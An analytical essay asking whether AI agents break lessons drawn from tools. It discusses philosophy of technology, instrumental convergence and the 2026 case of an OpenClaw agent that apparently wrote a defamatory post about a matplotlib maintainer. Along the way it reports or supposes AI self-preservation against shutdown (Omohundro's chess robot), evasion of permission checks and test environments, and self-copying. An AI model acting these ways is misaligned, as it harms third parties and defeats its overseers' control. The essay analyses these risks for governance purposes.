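# Does AI Agency Invalidate Lessons from Earlier Technologies?

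## What tools and agents are, and how lessons are drawn from past technology

Lawmakers, judges and engineers usually reason about a new technology from older ones. They have rules for cars, medicines, firearms and power saws, and long experience of which rules worked. Most of these older technologies are tools, which have effects only through a person's use of them and do not choose how to reach a goal. An AI agent fits this description badly because it is an AI system that receives a goal, chooses steps toward it and carries them out with limited supervision. People disagree about whether the old lessons still apply to such systems. Some argue that rules for passive things rest on assumptions that do not hold for things that act. Others reply that people have long dealt with employees, animals and autopilots, which also act, and that existing law can handle AI agents too.

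### How an AI agent works

A current AI agent is built around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. On its own, a language model only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software that gives it a memory and lets it operate other programs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) call this software "scaffolding" in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*.

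This software runs a loop. It gives the model the goal, a list of available actions and a record of what has happened so far. The model outputs the text of one action, such as a command to run some code or a message to send. The software executes that action and adds the result to the record. The loop repeats with the updated record until the model signals that the task is finished or a limit stops it. A model retains nothing between sessions, so many agents save notes to files and load them when the next one starts.

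Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a calendar program that crashes in leap years. The agent may search the files for the code that handles dates, run the program to reproduce the crash, change two lines, run the tests, find that the change has broken something else, and try again. The programmer chose the goal but none of these steps, whereas every step of an ordinary script is written beforehand by a programmer. But the agent can reach only what people have connected to it. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, points out that such agents still work within permissions and guardrails that humans set.

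### Agency by degree

Agency here means the capacity to pursue goals by choosing actions. Computer scientists have never agreed on where it begins. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, compare seven definitions from 1995 to 2024. In the oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, which includes a thermostat. A 2023 definition excludes thermostats because it requires actions that keep contributing to a goal over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel prefer to grade systems along four dimensions.

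- **Autonomy** is the capacity to act without outside direction. The scale has six levels, which the two adapted from the car industry's levels of automated driving. At the bottom a system acts only as its principal dictates (the principal is the party on whose behalf it acts). At the top it works with no oversight at all.
- **Efficacy** is the power to affect an environment. It combines how much a system can change with where it operates: in a simulation, in the real world by way of human intermediaries, or directly on physical things.
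- **Goal complexity** runs from a single goal that the system pursues directly, through goals that it must break into subgoals and balance against one another, to goals that it generates for itself.
- **Generality** is the range of tasks and domains that a system can handle.

A thermostat has one goal, one measurement and one switch, so it ranks near the bottom for autonomy, goal complexity and generality. It ranks oddly high for efficacy, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grid gives level 3 out of 5 to a system with constrained effects on a physical environment. A chatbot that just answers questions affects the world only through the people who read its answers, so with equally constrained effects it would get level 2. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer the grid as a rough guide and allow that its weightings may need adjusting, and the thermostat's efficacy score illustrates why. The chatbot is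 far more general than the thermostat, but it has little autonomy because it replies only when a person sends a message.

A coding agent ranks well above both on goal complexity because it divides a task into parts and revises its plan as results come in. Its autonomy depends on the settings. If it must ask before every command, a person stays engaged throughout, which puts it at the third of the six levels. If its owner lets it run overnight and looks only when something goes wrong, it is closer to the fifth. Its efficacy is hard to grade because none of the three kinds of environment quite covers what it can do. It can delete a company's database or publish a web page without a human intermediary and without touching a physical object.

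The same language model can power both a chatbot and a highly autonomous agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that an agent's profile may vary greatly with its environment and scaffolding. Much of a system's agency therefore comes from human decisions, often made by whoever deploys it rather than by the company that trained the model.

None of the four dimensions measures consciousness, that is, whether a system has experiences. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that their account does not require humanlike mental states; for example, a robot may cross a room and complete complex work there without having humanlike beliefs about the room. Moral responsibility, or being a fit target for blame, is separate from both agency and consciousness. A newborn child has experiences, but nobody blames it. An ant colony pursues goals, but few people would call it conscious or guilty. In law, an agent is a person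 who acts for a principal and can bind that principal, for instance by signing a contract. An AI agent is not a legal agent merely because the two share a name.

### Reasoning from precedent

An argument from precedent has three parts: a past case, a property that the new case shares with it, and a lesson. The lesson carries over only if the shared property produced the result in the past case. Comparisons with asbestos and genetically modified organisms shaped early debates about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, as Matthijs Maas recalls in *AI is Like…*, a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI. Asbestos causes disease because its fibres are thin enough to breathe in and too long and durable for the lungs to clear. A nanomaterial in the form of long, durable fibres has the same property, so the lesson "keep it out of the air that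 workers breathe" applies to it. A nanomaterial locked inside a coating may share with asbestos only its tiny dimensions and its early promise, neither of which made anyone ill on its own. The coating may be dangerous for some other reason, but the asbestos case is not evidence that it is.

An argument from past technology can fail in two ways. The new technology may lack the property that the lesson is thought to depend on, or it may have that property when the lesson actually depended on something else. Lessons from tools are usually based on the fact that a tool does nothing until a person acts, and much of the dispute about AI agents is over how many of those lessons depend on that fact.

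The precedent people think of first depends a good deal on what they call the new technology. In lawsuits over AI image generators, plaintiffs described the models as collage tools that store compressed copies of artists' pictures, which suggests copyright infringement. Others compared a model to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture, which suggests that training a model is fair use or falls outside copyright altogether. The LawAI review groups 55 such analogies by whether they describe what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what it is for, or what side effects it has. They include tool, product, agent, organism, mind, animal, slave, weapon, labour substitute, pollutant and "autocomplete on steroids".

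Maas declines to rank them. He thinks an analogy can be more or less tenuous, and more or less suited to a purpose, but not wrong in itself. That is reasonable when the analogy only helps someone picture a system. But when a policymaker draws a causal lesson from it, that lesson can be false, as it would be for the coated nanomaterial.

Arguments about AI agents rely mostly on four framings, or descriptions of AI as a kind of thing: product, organism, mind and employee. The first three appear almost word for word in Maas's list, and "employee" is close to his "labour substitute".

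| Framing | Precedents it selects | Whom it makes answerable |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Defective cars, medicines and machines; safety tests and recalls | The developer, meaning the company that trains and supplies the model |
| Employee | Staff and others who act on someone's behalf | The deployer, meaning the person or organisation that puts the agent to work |
| Released organism | Invasive species, escaped animals, engineered organisms | Whoever kept or released it, if anyone can trace the release |
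| New kind of mind or species | Encounters between peoples or species; the legal status of animals and companies | Unsettled: perhaps the system itself, perhaps its makers |

Each framing also leaves something out. Maas observes that regulators who treat AI systems as products can regulate them under existing product-safety law, but that this law may miss risks that arise during development and harms to fundamental rights that do not look like harms to a consumer. The employee framing brings in vicarious liability, which makes one party liable for another's wrong even when the first party is not at fault, as an employer is for an employee. Psychologists have tested whether the choice of words also changes how people assign blame.

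### The Shambaugh case

One incident from February 2026 is unusually well documented, and the four framings lead to different conclusions about who or what was to blame. It began with OpenClaw, a free AI agent for chores such as managing calendars and summarising email. The developer Peter Steinberger had released it in November 2025, according to the news article *Agents Unleashed*. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and works with language models from any company. There is no central server between user and agent, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026), so nobody can shut down every copy at once.

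Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month, and reviews changes that outsiders propose. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the first of four posts about the incident, Shambaugh (2026) explains that the project was receiving a surge of poor contributions from coding agents and had begun to require a human who could show that they understood any new code. An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun then proposed a minor speed improvement. The programmer Willison (2026) noted at the time that it was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh closed the proposal. He later explained that he had written up the task as an exercise for newcomers, and had spent longer on the write-up than the change would have taken him. The maintainers afterwards judged the improvement too fragile to accept from anyone.

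The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", and linked to it from the discussion of the refused code. It had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the wider internet for personal information. The post blamed the refusal on insecurity and prejudice, and presented invented details as fact. The agent later published an apology and kept proposing changes to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, generally when people had followed a link straight to its post.

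In that first post Shambaugh held that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for it in theory, but that in practice nobody could find out whose computer it was running on. Some days later the operator came forward, still anonymous. In the statement that Shambaugh reproduces, the operator calls the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, which protected the operator's own data, and it switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything it did. That arrangement makes trouble for the product framing, since no single developer supplied the model. The operator had told the agent to find bugs, fix them, check for replies on a schedule and blog often. When it reported comments, the usual answer was along the lines of "you respond, dont ask me". The operator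 had thought the risk to others small: "At worst, maintainers can close the PR and block the account", runs a line that commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, quoted back with some anger. ("PR" stands for pull request, a proposed code change.)

The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication. One sentence of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but it comes between two denials and is almost certainly missing a "not". The operator says the only correction given after the complaints came in was "you should act more professional". The operator has not explained why the agent kept running for six days after the post appeared, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also notes.

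The operator also published the agent's "soul" file, a plain-English page that sets an OpenClaw agent's character and that the agent may edit. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". It contained none of the contrived wording that people use to get around a model's safety training, and it did not mention attacking anyone. The operator cannot say which model added those two instructions or when. In a passage that Hacker News commenters quoted, the operator supposes that the file drifted after the agent joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

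Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without anyone's instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. His best evidence for the first is the speed of the research and writing, and a log of the account's public activity that he compiled with a reader's help. The log shows the account active day and night for 59 hours, with the attack posted eight hours in. This is good evidence that software was doing the work but much weaker evidence about whose idea the attack was, because the operator could have sent a one-line message at any point in those hours, and no one outside has seen the private logs. No one can verify the statement or the soul file either, and whoever wrote them has an obvious motive to play down the operator's part. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say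 This AI Agent Cyberbullied* cites a fill-in-the-blanks template on the agent's blog as a sign that someone had directed it to produce overheated posts, in which case a careless individual is to blame. Research on AI accountability has since started from the assumption that the agent acted on its own. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes an "autonomous attack", but its source for the incident is Shambaugh's own report, so it adds no independent evidence about whether the operator was involved.

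Shambaugh thinks the exact scenario matters little, because personal harassment has become easy and hard to trace either way. That may well be true for the next victim, but the scenario matters a great deal to anyone looking for a precedent. If the operator ordered the post, a person chose a harm and used a technology to carry it out, and there are centuries of rules for such misuse. If the operator wrote a combative soul file and then stopped watching, the nearest precedents are negligence cases, such as an owner letting a bad-tempered dog roam. If the agent's own edits gradually changed the file, no person chose the harm or the character that made it likely, and a comparable case among earlier tools is much harder to find.

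## Whether technology was ever neutral: the debate before AI

Many philosophers of technology rejected the idea that tools are passive long before AI agents existed. Some argued that ordinary objects such as bridges and guns influence how people act, and others that technology as a whole has escaped human control. If either group is right, technology has always acted in some sense, and AI agents may be less of a break with the past than they seem. Whether they are depends largely on the sense in which earlier technologies acted.

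### The neutrality thesis

According to the neutrality thesis, the uses of a technology can be good or bad, but the technology itself is neither. The same knife, for example, can peel an orange for a starving person or kill an innocent one. *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill*, by the philosopher Joseph Pitt (2014), is the fullest defence of the thesis and takes its title from a slogan of the American gun lobby.

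Pitt argues that values belong to people, not artefacts, though he does not deny that artefacts have effects or that designers act on their values. On his account, a value moves a person to prefer one outcome and act to bring it about, so only something that can prefer and act has values. Someone who inspects a bridge will find stone and mortar of a certain height and weight, but no value. The drawings would not show one either, since a low arch could come from thrift, taste or spite. A large project also involves many people who want different things, so there is no obvious way to decide whose values the finished object contains.

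The neutrality thesis has a practical attraction because it stops people from blaming their machines for their own actions. If only people have values, then only people are to blame, and the law should concentrate on what they do with a technology.

But part of Pitt's case is true by definition. If only a chooser can have values, a bridge has none, but a critic can drop the word "values" and ask whether the bridge reliably favours some people over others. *On Guns and other Devices*, by the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, makes this point with Pitt's own example of guns. A society in which guns circulate freely is different from one that controls them strictly, and that can be true even if a person freely chose every shooting.

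### Winner's two claims

In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner gave two separate arguments that they do.

Winner's first claim is that a design can settle a dispute within a community. In the 1880s, the owner of a Chicago harvesting-machine factory was fighting a union of skilled iron moulders, and he installed new moulding machines that unskilled workers could run. By Winner's account, the machines made worse castings at a higher cost and the factory gave them up after three years, but by then the union was gone. A design can also settle a dispute unintentionally, as Winner thought happened with the mechanical tomato harvester. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine, which only large farms could afford, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in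 1973.

Winner also claimed that some technologies require a particular political arrangement, or at least fit one much better than the alternatives. His clearest example is the atomic bomb. A state that owns one needs a strict chain of command to control it, however democratic the state is otherwise. Winner distinguished arrangements that a technology strictly requires from those it merely favours, and arrangements inside the technical system from those in the society around it. For example, a nuclear power station needs disciplined staff who follow procedures, but it does not require the country around it to become authoritarian. Many democracies have run reactors for half a century without doing so.

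The two claims imply different remedies. If a design favours one side of a dispute, people can change the design. But if a technology really does require a certain kind of rule, people can only choose whether to have the technology at all.

### The Long Island bridges

Winner's most famous example of a design that settles a dispute is the low overpasses on Long Island's parkways, which were landscaped roads for private cars. Robert Moses, who controlled much of the New York region's public building from the 1920s to the 1960s, built some 200 of these overpasses. According to Winner, Moses made them low to keep out buses, and with them the poor and Black New Yorkers who might otherwise have come to Jones Beach.

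The sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced the story to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, and from there to interviews with Sidney Shapiro, an engineer who had worked for Moses, and a planner who had noticed the low bridges decades later and measured one with a yardstick. Joerges thought the story was wrong. American parkways generally excluded buses and trucks, so Moses could hardly have allowed buses even if he had wanted to. Taller bridges would also have cost more. People without cars could reach Long Island's beaches by other routes, and Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper, replying to Joerges in the same journal, printed a bus timetable as evidence. The historian Kenneth Jackson, quoted in History News Network's *Fact Check*, likewise says that the man in charge of designing the bridges attributed their height to cost.

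Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, also doubted the story until he measured the bridges. He compared the 20 original overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on three slightly older parkways nearby. *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (Braverman, 2017) gives his average clearances as 2.73 metres on the Southern State (eastbound) and 2.94, 3.08 and 3.13 metres on the others. Campanella concluded that Shapiro had probably told the truth.

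On height, these measurements refute Joerges's statement that Moses did nothing different from other parks commissioners, but they do not establish why he built the bridges so low. Campanella himself confirms that all the early parkways banned buses for aesthetic reasons, as NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* reports. Buses were therefore already banned from the Southern State when it opened, and the low bridges would make a difference only if somebody later lifted the ban. Moses may have wanted his policy to outlast him, or he may have been saving money on masonry for a road that no bus would use. His bigotry is well documented and a racist motive is likely, but the evidence for that motive is still one engineer's recollection and a height difference of 20 to 40 centimetres. The evidence that the bridges themselves kept people from the beach is even weaker, since buses could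 take local roads. Moses also blocked a railway branch to Jones Beach, which may well have done more to keep people away.

Winner's general claim does not depend on Moses's motives, as Joerges recognised in *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999), his reply to Woolgar and Cooper. He objected instead that no artefact has power because of its shape. In his view, power depends on who has the recognised right to use the artefact, and people can always renegotiate that right. This goes too far. A coach full of high school students later hit one of the low bridges on the Southern State, and no change in the rules would have got it through. But Joerges is right that a bridge's height decides very little by itself. Its effect on the poor depends on who owns a car, where the buses run and what the law allows. This leaves a modest version of Winner's claim, which the tomato harvester supports better than the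 bridges do: in given circumstances, a design can favour some people over others, whether or not anybody intended it.

Joerges expected citations of Moses's bridges to decline, but writers still cite them. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026), for example, return to the bridges before moving on to social media algorithms.

### Artefacts that share in action

If the effect of a bridge depends on cars, bus routes and laws as well as on its height, it may be a mistake to ask whether the power lies in the object or in the person. The French sociologist Bruno Latour thought so. In 1988, under the pseudonym Jim Johnson, he published an article about an automatic door closer. The device does the job of a porter, but it also makes the door hard to open for small children, the very old and anyone whose arms are full. Joerges points out that Latour's view differs from Winner's because Latour gives the door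 no fixed politics. Its effects come from its connections with other things, so a millionaire carrying a stack of boxes has the same trouble as a furniture remover.

Latour later applied this to guns, and rejected both "guns kill people" and "guns don't kill people; people kill people." He argued that a gun does not kill on its own, but that holding one changes a person. Someone angry enough to throw a punch may form a new aim and shoot if they have a gun. Latour therefore attributed the action to the person and the gun together. He called anything that makes a difference to a course of action an "actant", whether or not it is human.

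The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek applied the idea to ethics. His main example in *Moralizing Technology* (2011) is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. The scan presents the foetus as a separate patient with measurements that can be normal or abnormal. Parents may then have to decide what to do about a suspected condition, and even refusing the scan becomes a decision they can feel responsible for. Verbeek thinks the parents' choice would not exist in this form without the scanner, so moral action is spread across people and things, even though the scanner does not deliberate. He concludes that designers are doing ethics whether they mean to or not, and should do it deliberately.

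This is a good description of how people come to act as they do, but it also makes a wet floor an actant, because the floor makes a difference to a fall. A vocabulary that covers the floor, the gun and the person holding it is useful for finding every cause of an outcome, but much less useful for distinguishing something that alters a person's options from something that selects among its own.

### Autonomous technology in Ellul and Winner

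Some older writing calls technology "autonomous" in a different sense from the one applied to AI agents. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul used the word in *The Technological Society* (published in French in 1954 and in English in 1964). His subject was "technique", of which machines were only a part. *The Technological System*, a textbook chapter on his work, explains that technique covers every method for achieving maximum efficiency in any field. Factories and bureaucracies are the leading examples, but Ellul also included methods in education, counselling, sport and politics.

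Ellul argues that technique escapes control through many ordinary decisions. People adopt the more efficient of two competing methods, and anyone who declines loses to those who accept. Each new method then creates problems that call for further methods. A farmer who buys a tractor to keep up with the neighbours takes on a loan, needs larger fields to repay it, and then needs chemicals and accounting to manage them. Each step is a sensible choice by someone, but together they lead to industrial agriculture, which nobody chose and no single farmer can stop. This is what Ellul meant when he wrote that technique "obeys its own laws", and it doesn't require the tractor to have a goal.

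*Autonomous Technology* (Winner, 1977) examines this idea at length. It separates three things that people lump together as technology: apparatus (physical devices), technique (the skills and procedures of technical activity) and organisation (the social arrangements around them). The combination of all three is usually what seems out of control. Winner's most useful addition is "reverse adaptation", which Mars Hill Audio summarises as the adjustment of human ends to suit the available means. A school system that adopts machine-marked exams because they are cheap may, after some years, come to value mainly the knowledge that such exams can measure, again without anything in the system intending it.

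The weaker version of Ellul's thesis, that competition makes many techniques very hard to refuse, is much more plausible than the strong version. The strong version is hard to believe because governments sometimes give up efficient techniques. Germany, for example, closed its last working nuclear power stations in 2023. In *Effective Resistance to Technology*, Winner (2024) asks whether Ellul's theory rules out effective resistance, and observes that new techniques commonly meet a wave of opposition, as industrial machinery did from the Luddites.

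### Butler and Wiener on machines with purposes

A few writers did worry about the machines themselves. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent a newspaper a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. It traced a line of descent from the lever and the pulley to the steam engine. Machines could not reproduce, but people built each generation and kept improving it. Butler predicted that humans would in time be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and he called for every machine to be destroyed.

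It is hard to tell how seriously Butler meant this. His machines do not need to rebel, because people serve them willingly and benefit from it, which is closer to Ellul than to a story about a disobedient robot. But Butler also expected inventors to give machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would do for them what intellect had done for people. No machine in 1863 had such a power, so that part of the letter was a forecast.

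Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, thought the forecast had begun to come true. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. His counterexample was a program that played checkers. A simple version scores each possible move on factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, using a fixed weight for each factor, and plays the highest-scoring move. A learning version periodically reviews its past games and adopts the weights that would best have matched the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer, who had chosen the factors and the aim of winning but could no longer foresee the moves or even the weights behind them.

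Wiener drew two warnings from such machines. First, a machine may act faster than people can understand what it is doing, so even a working off switch doesn't help, because nobody knows in time to use it. Second, if people cannot interfere once the machine has started, they must be sure that its goal is what they really want and not "a colorful imitation of it". He imagined a learning machine that trained on war games and then took charge of real weapons. If the game's scoring rules did not match the country's interests, the machine might win on points while destroying the country.

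Not all of Wiener's examples involve choice. He also described a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner with stock that can't be sold. A fixed program could do that, and so could a careless manager with an ordinary production line. The checkers program is different because it chooses its own moves and revises how it chooses them. Its freedom was very narrow, and its mistakes could do no worse than lose a game, but Wiener thought this freedom was enough to set it apart from earlier technology. The machines of Butler's day had only power, he wrote, and people could not carry over to the new ones "the assumptions which seemed axiomatic a generation ago". The argument that lessons from tools don't apply to machines that choose is therefore more than sixty years old.

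### Three claims about technology that acts

These writers defended three different claims, and people who argue about AI often switch between them. Winner, Latour and Verbeek argued that technology biases its users. Their examples were bridges, doors, guns and scanners, none of which makes choices. Ellul argued that technology develops beyond anyone's control, and he counted filing systems and sports training as technology. Wiener argued that a particular machine chooses its actions. Checking such a claim requires looking at how the machine works.

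A chatbot may steer people toward its makers' opinions, and competition between companies may make AI very hard to slow down. But philosophers made the same complaints about bias and runaway development when they wrote about parkways and production methods, so neither problem is evidence that AI agents are a new kind of case. If anything, old remedies may apply, such as changing the design or agreeing on limits that bind every competitor.

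An AI agent's ability to choose, however, challenges a part of the neutrality thesis that Winner left alone. Pitt could admit that every bridge on Long Island favours drivers and still insist that a person decided on each harmful act. If the agent MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh without instructions, no person decided on that act. Pitt could answer that people built the agent, gave it a character and left it running, and present-day defenders of the tool view say much the same. But those people decided to accept a risk, not to attack Shambaugh.

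## The case that systems which act break lessons drawn from tools

### Harari's claim

The historian Yuval Noah Harari is probably the best-known defender of the view that AI breaks with all earlier technology. In 2023 he called it "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself" and contrasted it with the atom bomb, because a human decided to bomb Hiroshima (Fortune, 2023). Harari's *Artificial Intelligence*, a post about his book *Nexus*, adds that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it. At Davos in January 2026 he compared AI to a knife that can decide by itself whether to cut salad or commit murder, according to Digital Watch's transcript, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). By October his phrase was "agents, not tools", and The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) reports his complaint that people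 usually compare AI with earlier technologies to play down the danger.

The claim that AI is the first technology to make its own choices is hard to defend, because Wiener's checkers program was already choosing its own moves by 1960. But the argument can hold even if AI isn't first. It depends on whether many past lessons relied on technologies being unable to choose, and whether AI agents make choices in settings where a bad one does more harm than it would in a game of checkers.

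*AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) rejects Harari's claim. Margaryan, who studies digital work at Copenhagen Business School, argues that an agent must act with forethought and intention and be able to reflect on itself, which machines cannot do. Harari may well be wrong by this definition. But a program that cannot reflect on itself can still choose a harmful step, so any rule that assumed the program would choose nothing still rests on a false assumption.

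### Four premises about tools

Harari says little about which old lessons will fail. The argument is stronger if it starts from the lessons and asks what made them work. Rules for tools often rest on one or more of four premises:

- a person must decide before harm occurs;
- the thing's behaviour does not change after its sale;
- the thing does not respond to the controls that people place on it;
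- the thing does not spread or persist by itself.

If a rule worked for tools because of an assumption that doesn't hold for AI agents, its record with tools is not evidence of how it will work with agents. This argument removes a reason to trust old rules, but it doesn't show that they fail.

A tool can hurt people by accident, as when a boiler bursts, but some harms take planning, such as a fraud or a campaign against someone's reputation, and with tools a person has to do the planning. That is why the law threatens people with punishment and tries to keep guns away from those likely to misuse them. *AGI isn't just a technology* makes the same distinction between something that kills by accident or misuse and something that decides to kill and makes a plan. An agent could plan and carry out harm even if its instructions contain no malice. If its owner tells it to reduce unpaid bills, it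 might work out that threatening letters bring in money fastest and send them overnight.

Apart from wear, a power saw's behaviour doesn't change after it leaves the factory, so people can rely for years on a test of one saw to learn about the others. An agent can change from one day to the next. It may load notes that it saved earlier, its owner may connect it to a new program, or the company behind its model may replace that model. OpenClaw agents may even edit the file that sets their character. Quite possibly, nobody has tested the resulting combination.

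A saw does not look for a way around its blade guard. Workers sometimes remove guards, but then the employer has a person to train or discipline. When a permission check blocks an agent, the refusal is added to the agent's record, much like an error message, and the model takes it into account when choosing its next action. It may stop and ask, or it may try another route to the same goal. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

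Software had already weakened the premise that tools do not spread on their own before agents arrived. Somebody has to manufacture every gun and every car, but in 1988 a program called the Morris worm copied itself onto thousands of computers. A worm uses only the routes its author wrote into it, while an agent with access to money and a rented server might find its own way to start a second copy and keep it running. The largest models need expensive hardware, which limits where such a copy could run undetected.

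### Why goals matter

An agent could do any of these things by mistake, but an argument about goals gives a reason to expect them more often than mistakes alone would cause. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers prevent it, even if their goals look harmless. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, illustrates this with a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible.

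Suppose a game-playing robot scores one point for each win and expects 1,000 more wins if it stays on. Its owner is about to unplug it. If it lets him, it scores nothing more. If it tries to block him, it succeeds half the time and loses ten points through the effort, so its expected score is 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 490. A robot that picks the action with the highest expected score will try to block him, though nobody gave it a goal of survival. By the same arithmetic, it would do better with more computing power, more money and spare copies of itself. Omohundro concludes that the robot would have reasons to break into computers and rob banks.

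In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turns this into a general thesis, which he calls instrumental convergence. He argues that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These goals include staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better and acquiring resources. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can pursue a goal without one, as when they file tax returns to avoid trouble.

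If the thesis is right, the four premises are likely to fail together. An agent that benefits from staying on has a reason to evade its controls and copy itself, and an agent that benefits from thinking better has a reason to modify itself.

But a different goal or an added penalty can change the chess robot's calculation. If its goal is only to win the present game, and the game will end before the owner reaches the plug, blocking him gains nothing. If the designers subtract 1,000 points for interfering with the owner, blocking scores −510 and the robot lets him pull the plug. Neither fix is complete. Even a robot that only has to fetch coffee, an example from Scientific American, has a reason to disable its off switch until the coffee arrives. Bostrom adds that an agent told to make 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources to recheck its count if checking had no downside. And a penalty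 works only if it also covers forms of interference that the designers did not think of.

Agents built on language models do not usually calculate scores like this, and developers train them to accept interruption. How far the argument applies to them depends on how consistently they plan toward distant goals. Bostrom allows that an agent with no easy way to gain resources may not find them worth pursuing. I expect a coding agent on an hour-long task to have much weaker reasons of this kind than an agent that runs a business for a year.

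### Means and ends

Harari compares AI to a knife that decides for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder, and such a knife would choose its own ends. Present AI agents mostly choose the means to ends that people give them. A coding agent, for example, repairs a calendar program because a programmer asked it to. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose a six-level scale of goal complexity, and only systems at the highest level generate their own goals without limit. If the case against old lessons required agents that choose their own ends, it would apply mostly to future systems.

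Most of the case holds even if people set the agent's goals. A person gave Omohundro's robot the goal of winning at chess, and the robot arrives at bank robbery as a means. The threatening letters, the bypassed permission check and the second copy on a rented server are all means too. An agent can therefore plan and carry out harm even when its owner has set a harmless goal.

Harari goes further, telling the Davos audience that AI agents can acquire "the will to survive" and that AI "immigrants" will have dubious political loyalties. An agent can avoid shutdown as a means of finishing a job without valuing its survival, and it may have no reason to resist once the job is done. If a person sets the goal and the agent chooses only the means, that person can narrow the goal, forbid certain methods and answer questions about both. People could correct much less if the agent chose its own goals.

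Vague instructions make it hard to tell whether an agent is choosing a means or adopting a new end. MJ Rathbun's operator told it to find bugs, fix them and blog often. If it then attacked Scott Shambaugh without further orders, the instructions don't show whether it was trying to get its code accepted or had adopted a new end of punishing him. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place the ability to interpret underspecified objectives at the same top level as the ability to generate goals, but everyday agents routinely interpret vague requests.

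### Cars, drugs and plutonium

Most precedents contain more than one lesson, and those lessons can depend on different premises. A crash-test laboratory drives a car into a barrier and treats the result as true of every car of that model. This works because the car does not change after sale and does not behave differently when it is being tested. An agent could do both, so a good test result is weaker evidence about an agent than about a car. But crash standards also brought seat belts and crumple zones, which protect people regardless of who caused the crash. That lesson carries over well to agents, because backups, spending limits and isolated machines limit the damage from a bad decision whether a person or an agent made it, as long as the agent can't switch off these protections or delete the backups.

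Drug approval has never assumed that harm requires a human decision, because nobody chooses a side effect. Regulators make the manufacturer show that a drug is safe and effective before sale. Trials start with a few volunteers and move to larger groups, and doctors keep reporting problems after the drug is on sale. All of this could apply to agents, but an agent's approval would not stay meaningful for as long as a drug's. The tablet in the pharmacy is chemically the same as the tablet in the trial, whereas an agent with new notes and new tools may behave differently from the one that passed. Regulators would therefore have to rely more on reports after release for agents than they do for drugs.

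Control of nuclear material depends heavily on the material staying where people put it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check each country's stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium against its records, and 8 kilograms of missing plutonium is enough to make them worry about a bomb. Plutonium can't copy itself, so a correct count stays correct until somebody moves some. But someone can copy an AI model without leaving anything missing from the count. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) makes the same contrast between fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, and AI models, which spread cheaply once their files are public.

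This failure has little to do with agency, though. A digital film has no goals and is just as easy to copy. Agency adds only the possibility that the agent makes the copy itself. The broader nuclear lesson, to control whatever is scarce, may still hold for the advanced chips that large models run on. Makrehchi's proposed controls include tracking computing power.

### Keeping AI a tool

If so many old lessons depend on passive tools, people could try to build only passive tools. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested this to the Singularity Institute, a group working on AI risk, in a 2012 critique reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. His example was Google Maps, which scores many routes and displays the best, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. Karnofsky described tools and agents as sets of instructions that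 both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. He argued that programmers can separate these steps and so can leave out the execution. He also objected that Omohundro had built goals into his definition of AI, thereby assuming the point in dispute.

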